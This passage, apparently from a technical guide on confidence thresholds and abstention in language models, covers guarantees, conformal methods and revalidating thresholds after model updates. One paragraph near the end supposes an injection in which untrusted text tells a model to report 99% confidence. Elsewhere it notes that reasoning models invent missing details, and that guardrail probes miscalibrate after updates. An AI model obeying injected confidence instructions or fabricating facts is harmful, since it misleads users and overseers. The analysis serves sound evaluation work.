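| Llama 2 13B | −6.6 | 4.9 | −59.9 | −2.5 | 19% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.6 | 21.4 | −25.1 | 7.7 | 33% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 | 48% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 58% | 6% |
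| SOLAR 10.7B | 34.4 | 35.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 73% | 29% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.0 | 38.4 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 73% | 26% |
| Yi 34B | 37.8 | 39.6 | 6.8 | 18.8 | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 | 39% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 90% | 9% |

At *c* = 2, the threshold raised every model's score. At *c* = 1, the accurate models gained little, because most of their doubtful answers were still more likely right than wrong. The weakest models gained the most, but the two small Llama 2 models still scored below zero at *c* = 2, so they would have done better by never answering.

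GPT-3.5 Turbo gained more from abstaining than Mixtral, which was about equally accurate, because it was better at ranking its likely errors. Mixtral scored higher when both models answered every question, but with a threshold for abstaining, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 11 points higher at *c* = 2 while withholding 61% of its answers.

For the open models, Plaut and colleagues also tried setting a threshold on the letter's logit, a raw score that isn't a probability. This raised Llama 3 8B's result from −24.3 to 9.8 at *c* = 2, almost as much as a threshold on the probability did.

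Twenty questions is a small sample for fitting a threshold, especially for an accurate model. GPT-4 Turbo was right 86.6% of the time, so a random set of ten questions has a 24% chance of containing no errors, which leaves nothing to fit a threshold to. Its score at *c* = 2 did not improve with ten questions, but rose by 5.2 points with 20 and by 5.9 with half of all the questions. Some thresholds also lowered scores on individual question sets. On the school science questions at *c* = 1, Mistral 7B's score fell from 41.9 to 35.2.

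### How many accepted answers a guarantee needs

A threshold that performs well on a small sample may still be unsafe. If 20 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Suppose an operator fixes the threshold in advance and wants to show that accepted error is below 5%. If it were really 5% or more, the chance that *n* accepted answers contain no errors would be at most 0.95ⁿ. For *n* = 59 this is about 0.048, so 59 accepted answers without an error support the claim at 95% confidence. If the test does turn up errors, it needs more answers:

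| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

Only accepted answers count toward the number needed to test a limit on the error rate. A 5% limit requires 59 accepted answers without an error, which takes about 236 labelled questions at 25% coverage. A 1% limit requires 299 accepted answers without an error.

The calculation fails if the operator searches for the threshold on the same questions, because each cutoff tried is another chance to pass by luck. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. Tests of different cutoffs share most of their answers, so the true figure is lower, though still above 5%.

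The simplest remedy is to check the chosen threshold on fresh questions, and the table then applies again. An operator who has too few questions for that can divide the 5% among the cutoffs. With 20 cutoffs, each gets 0.25%, and the requirement rises from 59 error-free answers to 117. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for image classifiers uses a binary search that tests only about ten cutoffs for 1,000 labelled examples, so each gets 0.5% and 104 error-free answers are enough. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) recommends that procedure for language models and notes that temperature scaling, though popular, lacks the statistical grounding for strict risk control.

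A third option is to fix the order of the tests. The operator starts with a strict cutoff and loosens it step by step, stopping at the first failure. An unsafe cutoff can be approved only if the first unsafe one tested passes, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many cutoffs follow. The starting cutoff must still accept enough answers, since one that accepts only 30 can never pass. This is a form of Learn Then Test, a general framework for choosing settings on held-out data. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) applies it beyond abstention, to two-way decisions in tasks such as content moderation, where it limits the error rate among the cases that get one of the two decisions.

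### Conformal methods

Conformal methods offer a different kind of guarantee, which holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions. Conformal risk control, the version most relevant here, limits a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. One such loss is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer from the system, with abstentions counted as harmless. With *n* labelled questions and a limit of *α*, the operator picks the lowest threshold for which

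$$\frac{\text{accepted wrong answers} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 500 questions and a limit of 2%, at most nine accepted answers can be wrong. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for a possible error on the next question.

Accepted error is harder to control because its denominator also changes with the threshold. If the single most confident answer is wrong, raising the threshold until only that answer remains raises accepted error to 100%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that a threshold that meets the limit on the labelled data may not meet it in general. A common approach gives each accepted wrong answer a loss of 1 − *α*, each accepted right answer a loss of −*α*, and each abstention zero. If the average loss is at most zero, accepted error is at most *α*. If a method can only guarantee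 that the average is below some small slack *β*, then

$$\text{accepted error} \le \alpha + \frac{\beta}{\text{coverage}}$$

A slack of 0.01 adds 2 percentage points to the bound at 50% coverage and 20 at 5% coverage, so the guarantee is weakest for systems that answer rarely.

Both kinds of guarantee work with any score and any model, because neither uses the meaning of the numbers. They do assume something about the questions. Conformal methods require exchangeability, meaning that the labelled questions and the future ones would be equally likely in any order. A random sample from the stream of real questions meets this condition as long as the stream stays the same. A set that an employee wrote by hand doesn't, and neither does last year's sample if users have since begun to ask harder questions. The 59-answer rule needs the slightly stronger assumption of independent draws. (Replacing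 the model also breaks both guarantees.)

A system can also meet an overall error limit while one group of questions has a much higher error rate. If the error rate is 3% on nine tenths of the accepted answers and 23% on the rest, the overall rate is 5%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) controls risk by group, which requires labelled questions from each group.

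### What weak error ranking does to coverage

No statistical method can make a poor score better at finding errors. With a useless score like Model A's, the only way to meet a stricter limit is to answer nothing. A fairly good score can have the same problem. The earlier two-valued score, which is high for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, has an AUROC of 0.8. If the model is right 70% of the time, its high-scoring answers still have an error rate of 9.7%, so coverage is zero under a 5% limit.

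*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measured how far abstention thresholds missed their target error rates, which ranged from 5% to 30%. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, the average miss was 0.181 when the score was the probability of the whole answer and 0.041 when it was semantic entropy. On a set of medical questions, the misses were 0.437 and 0.332, so neither score was much use. Where a score gave zero coverage at every target, the paper counted the model's ordinary error rate as the miss. Despite the title, semantic entropy alone did best for this model on all three question sets, ahead of combinations with a trained probe.

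### Training a model for selection

A developer can also train the model for selective prediction. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank their right answers above their wrong ones by confidence, instead of rewarding calibration, as *CALIBER* and similar methods do. Their method, RLSR, sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence. It rewards a right answer and penalizes a wrong one by the same weight, which increases with the answer's rank. In a batch of three, the weights are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, from the least to the most confident answer.

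The table compares this with other training for Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Training | ECE | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Accuracy of the most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Right answers and calibration | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The calibration reward gave by far the lowest ECE, but RLSR's most confident answers were more accurate. Higher overall accuracy doesn't explain this, because RLSR's confidence also differed more between right and wrong answers on questions where all three trained models were right or all three were wrong. On those questions, its mean confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for the calibration-trained model.

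Luo and colleagues then tried the models on medical exam questions (MedQA), where each was right 57–59% of the time. They chose thresholds on 1,272 questions, aiming for 75% accuracy among accepted answers, and tested them on another 1,273. The model trained only on right answers never reached the target, with or without temperature scaling. The calibration-trained model reached 81.0% on the first set but 72.2% on the second, at 1.4% coverage. RLSR reached 78.9% on both, at 3.0% coverage.

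Those percentages rest on very few answers. The coverage figures imply that the calibration-trained model got 17 of 21 accepted answers right on the first set and 13 of 18 on the second, where one more right answer would have met the target. RLSR got 30 of 38 right on each set, which is too few answers to show, at 95% confidence, that its true accuracy is above 75%. The trial illustrates how few questions a 7-billion-parameter model can answer under a strict limit, but it is too small to settle which training method is safer.

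RLSR still needs an external threshold. *SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026) builds selective prediction into fine-tuning, so that training optimizes performance on the questions the model chooses to answer. The researchers report better abstention than standard baselines on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and a medical dataset, while accuracy remained high.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

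Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most models learn to guess instead of abstaining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them during base training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could prevent such errors by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know.

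According to Kalai and colleagues, developers have little incentive to teach models to abstain. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were scored this way. This is the scoring rule above with *c* = 0, which makes the threshold zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but with a penalty of *c* = 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −51 points per 100 questions, against −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini. The newer model was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered,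 so even at this mild penalty it would have scored higher by declining every question.

The incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but how strongly it influences developers is harder to establish. The hallucination rate of Google's models fell sharply after Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. This timing is consistent with developers responding to the incentive, but it does not prove that they did.

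### Telling the model the stakes

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it. Their 2025 paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses 3. For that version, they tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four reasoning models from late 2025. They also tested an outside check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The table shows the average score per question with *c* = 1.

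| Model | Plain question | Outside check | Stakes in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the stakes helped every model and added almost no overhead. The outside check alone did better than stating the stakes for two of the models and about the same for the other two, but it required two extra calls. Combining the two methods worked best for every model.

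The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors stated in the prompt rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. An operator cannot rely on the instruction alone when the stakes are high.

### Questions that have no answer

A model should abstain on some questions no matter how much it knows. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug prescribed per kilogram to give a dog, without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing details, false premises, outdated information or no known answer. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

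Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training targets. When a question lacked necessary details, the reasoning models often invented them. Letting them reason longer raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally left abstention the same or made it worse.

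Tests on Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, suggest the same cause. Instruction tuning and preference training increased abstention in most question categories, but not for questions with missing context. Training with rewards for checkable answers then reduced abstention. One plausible reason is that these rewards, like most benchmarks, give no credit for justified abstention.

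These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result does not show that reasoning models inevitably answer too readily. GPT-5-thinking-mini, for instance, declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions, even though they have answers.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. An external check of the activations or the written reasoning might therefore catch some of these cases, although reading the reasoning made the AbstentionBench judge mistakenly flag more answerable questions. A system prompt that described when to abstain also helped, without significantly increasing needless abstentions.

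### Inside or outside the model

A threshold applied outside the model lets the operator set the penalty for errors, *c*. The same model can serve a quiz game at *c* = 1 and a medical service at *c* = 9 without retraining, and the operator can test each threshold against graded answers. This method needs a score that reliably ranks right answers above wrong ones, which many closed models don't provide, and enough labelled questions to support the claimed error rate.

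Abstention inside the model needs neither. It is also more useful to the person asking, because the model can identify the missing detail or answer part of the question, whereas a threshold only withholds the answer. For questions with false premises or missing facts, this may matter more than the score, especially if the operator's labelled set contains only answerable questions. If the operator adds unanswerable questions and grades every definite answer to them as wrong, the choice of threshold will at least reflect them.

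The developer sets the model's internal cutoff for abstaining without knowing how much wrong or missing answers would harm the operator. If the model answers too readily, the operator can withhold more answers by applying a threshold to a confidence score. If it declines too readily, the operator has no answer to score and can only prompt it again or choose another model. An operator with a good confidence score and enough labeled questions is therefore safer starting with a model that answers readily and filtering its answers. If either is missing, the model's own abstention is the main protection against wrong answers, and the operator should still measure the error rate among accepted answers on graded questions.

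## Reusing a confidence signal after the model is replaced

When an operator sets a confidence threshold using one model's graded answers, the threshold has been tested only on that model. A successor can assign confidence scores quite differently, even if it answers more questions correctly. In an invented example, an operator puts 1,000 questions to an old model and its successor, and accepts every answer with a score of at least 0.8.

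| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 850 |
| Answers accepted | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 | 114 |
| Accepted error | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 276 of 300 | 36 of 150 |

The new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but its confidence scores cluster near 0.95, so almost every answer passes the existing threshold. As a result, users get nearly five times as many unflagged errors as before.

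Accepted error depends on the accuracy *a*, the share *t* of right answers that pass the threshold and the share *f* of wrong answers that pass it:

$$\text{accepted error} = \frac{(1-a)\,f}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

The upgrade halved 1 − *a*, from 0.30 to 0.15, but *f* rose from 0.08 to 0.76. A benchmark result for the new model gives only *a*.

The new model gives 260 more right answers and 90 more wrong ones, so the operator is better off if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2.9 times the credit for a right one. At *c* = 9, replacing the model lowers the total from 360 points to −190.

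A higher threshold may or may not fix the problem. If the new model still ranks its answers as well as the old one did, some threshold, perhaps 0.96, will again pass 82% of the right answers and 8% of the wrong ones. The system would then accept 711 answers, 12 of them wrong, for an error rate of 1.7%, which is lower than before the upgrade. If nearly all the scores are exactly 0.95, no threshold can separate those answers. The operator can spot ties by looking at the scores, but needs graded answers to find out whether small differences between scores help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

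### Thresholds carried across model changes

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this kind of failure on a related task, detecting harmful prompts with a probe on a model's activations. They set the threshold on the probe's score to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in an updated model without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

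AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in those tests, so an operator who monitored only error ranking would not have noticed a problem. In a larger set of tests on more layers of the models, an AUROC check detected 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check that estimated the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts detected 91.8%.

Resetting the threshold on those stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels, because a harmless prompt stays harmless when the model changes. In question answering, however, a new model gives new answers, and someone has to grade them unless the questions are multiple choice.

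The right threshold can differ widely between models that do the same job. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across the models. In the worst case, a small Gemma model lost 28 points of F1, a combined score for missed cases and false alarms, when it used another model's threshold.

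*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares question answering by two sizes of GPT-4.1 rather than by successive versions. Students on a graduate course had each model answer questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science set, 50 times each. A rule that accepts the majority answer when at least 80% of the samples agree would accept 62% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers, of which 36% were wrong, and 77% of GPT-4.1's, of which 48% were wrong. It would let through about 46% of the smaller model's errors and 71% of the larger one's. The larger model was no more accurate on these questions, but its samples agreed more often. The students did not record which snapshots they used, but a smaller rerun with recorded versions also found more agreement from the larger model at equal accuracy.

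Some changes are easier to repair than others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The scores measure quality rather than confidence, but using a fixed threshold causes the same problem.

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. This was mainly a shift, so adjusting the scale can repair the average, though it leaves most differences between individual proposals in place.
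- Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. No single shift of the scale can reproduce that, so the operator has to score the items again.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which leaves a threshold almost nothing to work with. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped to tell sound proposals from flawed ones.

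The Mistral failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the model had no such problem when it judged code reviews. A published test of a new model with a different prompt or task could therefore miss a collapse in the spread of scores that would ruin a particular application.

Fine-tuning a model also replaces it. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) fine-tuned open models on one task after another. Before the first update, it set a threshold that turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. (The paper calls this rate coverage, but it is not the share of questions a system answers.) In the most extreme case, the rate for Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three points of where it started. With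 ten training methods designed to preserve accuracy, the rate still fell by 22 to 30 points on a mixed sequence of tasks. Stable accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an old threshold still works.

### When a different signal becomes the better one

An upgrade can also change which confidence signal an operator should use. Hsiao tested up to 18 models as judges of other texts, so the results bear on question answering only indirectly. For the GPT models that return logprobs, Hsiao compared logprob-based scores and stated confidence with experts' ratings of summaries. As the criteria became more subjective, the logprob-based score held up better for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence held up better for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Four models from one family can't establish a general rule, but they show that advice about which signal to use can become outdated.

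The prompt that asks for confidence has the same problem. Hsiao added to the prompt a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. On nine fact-checking tasks, these additions cut calibration error by 4.5 percentage points for five older models and by 3.1 for five newer ones. But the older models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true and false claims, fell by 1.8 points, while the newer models' rose by 0.7. GPT-4.1 lost 2.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.2. An operator who falls back to an older model during an outage should check that the current prompt suits it.

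### Changes behind the same name

Operators may not know that a model has changed, because the provider can point an API name at a new version without telling anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

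In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They sent the one-letter prompt "x" and tracked the logprobs of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Public weights protect an operator from such changes only if it runs the model in-house rather than renting it from a hosting company.

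This check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for one based on MMLU questions. In tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs logprobs, which many closed models no longer return. An alarm is a reason to rerun a graded test, but it doesn't show that the threshold has failed, since a change of hardware or software can also set it off.

Answers vary even when the model stays the same. In a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (also described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*), the same version changed its answer when asked again 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on a trial in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found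 a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. One changed answer is thus weak evidence of an update. An operator has to run the current model on the same questions twice to know how much change is normal.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators test model updates before adopting them, as they would updates to any other software they depend on. This works only if the provider announces the change and keeps the old version running for a while.

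### The same model on new questions

A threshold can also fail because the questions change. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and an unfamiliar question set. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions compared with the familiar ones, so a single threshold accepted too many wrong answers to them.

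As a remedy, they trained a calibrator, a small classifier that uses the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives the share of questions the system could answer at two accuracy levels.

| Confidence score | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
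| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third question set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The third question set helped even though it differed from the unfamiliar set in the test, so an operator can prepare for new questions without knowing exactly what they will be. All of these figures assume the best threshold for the test mix, so they show only the damage to error ranking. An operator who kept a threshold from SQuAD would probably have missed the target accuracy as well.

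Later work on newer models found the opposite failure, in which the system answers too few questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* applied a threshold set on MMLU to ARC, a dataset of school science questions. The system answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was set on ARC itself. With Qwen and Gemma models, it answered none under the MMLU threshold.

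Thresholds sometimes carry over. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) scored the individual claims in long answers, and moving a threshold from one dataset to another lowered performance by at most 0.028 on the paper's measure. Moving a threshold from one scoring method to another worked much worse. When the confidence score comes from the answering model, replacing the model also replaces the scorer, which may be why a model swap can do so much damage. An operator can keep an outside scorer, such as the one Hayes and colleagues trained, but still has to test it on the new model's answers.

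### Errors that leave confidence high

Even a freshly set threshold catches only errors that lower the confidence score, such as guesses. It misses falsehoods that the model learned in training and repeats in every sample. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 gave every student a confident wrong answer, although the students wrote their own prompts.

Some of those apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, and some of the confidence came from an option's position in the list. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the option with the same content on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Shuffling is an easy way to expose confidence that depends on position, but it can't expose a real misconception, because the model will choose the same wrong answer wherever it appears.

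Checking answers against a model from another family catches fewer of these errors than it would if the two models erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 questions. Both were wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as their general preferences among the options would predict. The two models agreed on between 22 and 29 of the 46 questions, so at least a third of the answers they agreed on were wrong. This was a small, exploratory test on very hard questions, and agreement should be more reliable on easier ones.

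Text in the prompt can also change a score without changing the facts. Hsiao did this deliberately with a warning about overconfidence. Zhang and Yang attached criticisms written for other proposals to sound proposals, and every judge they tried this on lowered its scores. Qwen 3.5's scores fell about three times as much as Qwen 3.6's. A web page or a user could presumably raise scores, such as by describing a false claim as verified and telling the model to report 99% confidence. Neither study tested such an attack. Until someone measures how often it succeeds, a system that reads untrusted text shouldn't rely on stated confidence to protect it from whoever wrote that text.

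A confidence score also doesn't show whether a correct answer is safe to give. Accurate instructions for making a poison should get a high score, and a more capable model will often score them higher. Blocking them requires a separate filter for harmful content.

### The case for and against relying on the signal

The argument for using confidence scores is that they take little effort and usually help. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the 20% of answers with the lowest stated confidence contained 45% of all errors, compared with the 20% expected from a random score. The paper's own method raised this to 50%, and withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy in all 36 of its test settings, by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The earlier tests also showed a benefit for most model families. In Plaut and colleagues' trial, even a threshold fitted on 20 questions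 helped every chat model when the penalty for a wrong answer was two points.

However, more than half of the errors lay outside that least confident fifth. These errors reach users, and resetting a threshold does little to catch them. Even among the tenth of answers with the highest stated confidence, one in ten was wrong.

An operator also cannot allow for instability by adding a safety margin, because the scores can move in either direction. Many models are overconfident, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types. A system that kept the threshold set for an overconfident predecessor could withhold a large share of Opus 4.6's correct answers.

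How much it matters that an old threshold no longer fits the new model depends on how the accepted answers are used. If people check every answer and use the score only to decide what to check first, a threshold that is somewhat off wastes some of their time. If the system releases accepted answers with no other check, the operator needs evidence of the new model's error rate on those answers, and evidence from the old model doesn't carry over.

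### A revalidation procedure

An update here means any change to the model, its snapshot, the prompt, the reasoning setting, the sampling settings or how the system computes the score. An alarm from a logprob monitor or a change in what users ask should trigger the same test. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from its tests of AI agents, also recommends repeating evaluations at regular intervals to detect silent degradation. The sample sizes below suit a 5% limit on accepted error and about 60% coverage.

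1. Keep about 700 questions drawn at random from real use, with reference answers where they exist. Include unanswerable questions if users ask them. Run the current model on the set twice and store its answers and scores.
2. Run the new model on 200 of the questions with the exact prompt and settings planned for deployment. Before grading anything, compare its coverage at the old threshold and its most common scores with the old model's.
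3. Grade the 200 new answers, compute AUROC and choose a new threshold.
4. Test that threshold once on the other 500 questions, and look at each important group of questions separately.
5. Run the new model alongside the old one on live questions before switching, and keep the old one available for a while afterwards.
6. After the switch, grade a random sample of accepted answers every week.

In the invented example, step 2 alone would have revealed the problem, because the old threshold would accept about 190 of 200 answers instead of 120. But unchanged coverage doesn't show that the old threshold still works, since the new model can accept as many answers as before with more errors among them. In step 6, a weekly sample of 50 accepted answers would contain about two errors if 4% of accepted answers were wrong, and six if 12% were.

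The figure of 200 questions for choosing a threshold comes from experiments by Shihab and colleagues, who refitted Llama-3 8B's threshold after each round of fine-tuning. The table shows how far the model's answer sets fell short of the target rate after each refit.

| Graded examples per task | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (old threshold) | 33.1 |
| 50 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 |
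| 200 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 |

A single threshold fitted on the same examples for all tasks left a shortfall of 5.6 points. Operators who handle very different kinds of question may therefore need a separate threshold and 200 graded answers for each kind.

At 60% coverage, the 500 test questions yield about 300 accepted answers. If at most eight of those 300 are wrong, an operator can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted answers is below 5%. A model whose true rate is 2% passes this test about 85% of the time. With the minimum from the earlier calculation, 59 accepted answers and no errors, the same model would fail 70% of the time. A model whose true rate is close to 5% needs far more labels. In *RouteNLP* (2026), which describes a system that passes low-confidence questions to stronger models, an observed failure rate of 4.2% on 500 examples had a 95%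 interval of 2.5% to 6.6%, which includes its 5% target. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true rate of 4% is below 5%, an operator would need roughly 2,700 accepted answers.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Many scores are missing, or more than half of the answers share one score | Do not deploy with this score; try another prompt or signal |
| The 95% interval for AUROC includes 0.5 | Do not use the score to withhold answers |
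| Ranking holds up, but the old threshold gives the wrong error rate | Deploy only with a new threshold that passes step 4 |
| More than eight errors in 300 accepted answers | Stop; try a stricter threshold on fresh questions, or keep the old model |
| One group of questions exceeds the limit | Send that group to people |

The cut-off of one half for shared scores comes from Zhang and Yang, who propose an audit of about 200 calls before each change of judge. They set it by convention after seeing some of their data. It is strict, since Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed it in Dai and Wang's tests. The AUROC check guards against a score that carries no information. A system that uses such a score may withhold the answers the model got right, according to *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026).

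Automatic recalibration can't replace the decision to stop using a model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested methods that adjust to changes over time, including one that rechecks the threshold in every time window. After a change that made the model worse, even the best method missed its target in 37% of the windows. The paper concludes that a person should decide what to do about the model.

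A second signal from another family is worth adding when the first one ranks errors reasonably well but still gives high scores to too many serious errors. The operator can estimate the benefit from the graded answers in step 4. In the invented example, the new model's accepted answers include 836 right ones and 114 wrong ones. Suppose the system also withholds any answer that a second model disagrees with, and the second model disagrees with 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. That leaves 46 errors among 798 answers, or 5.7%. If the two families share more mistakes, so that the second model disagrees with only 30% of the wrong answers, the error rate among accepted answers is 9.6%. Both rates are above the old model's 4%, so the operator still has to reset the first threshold. The operator also has to retest the pair whenever the second model is updated. Catching mistakes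 that both families make requires a check that doesn't depend on a language model's memory, such as a reference document or an expert.
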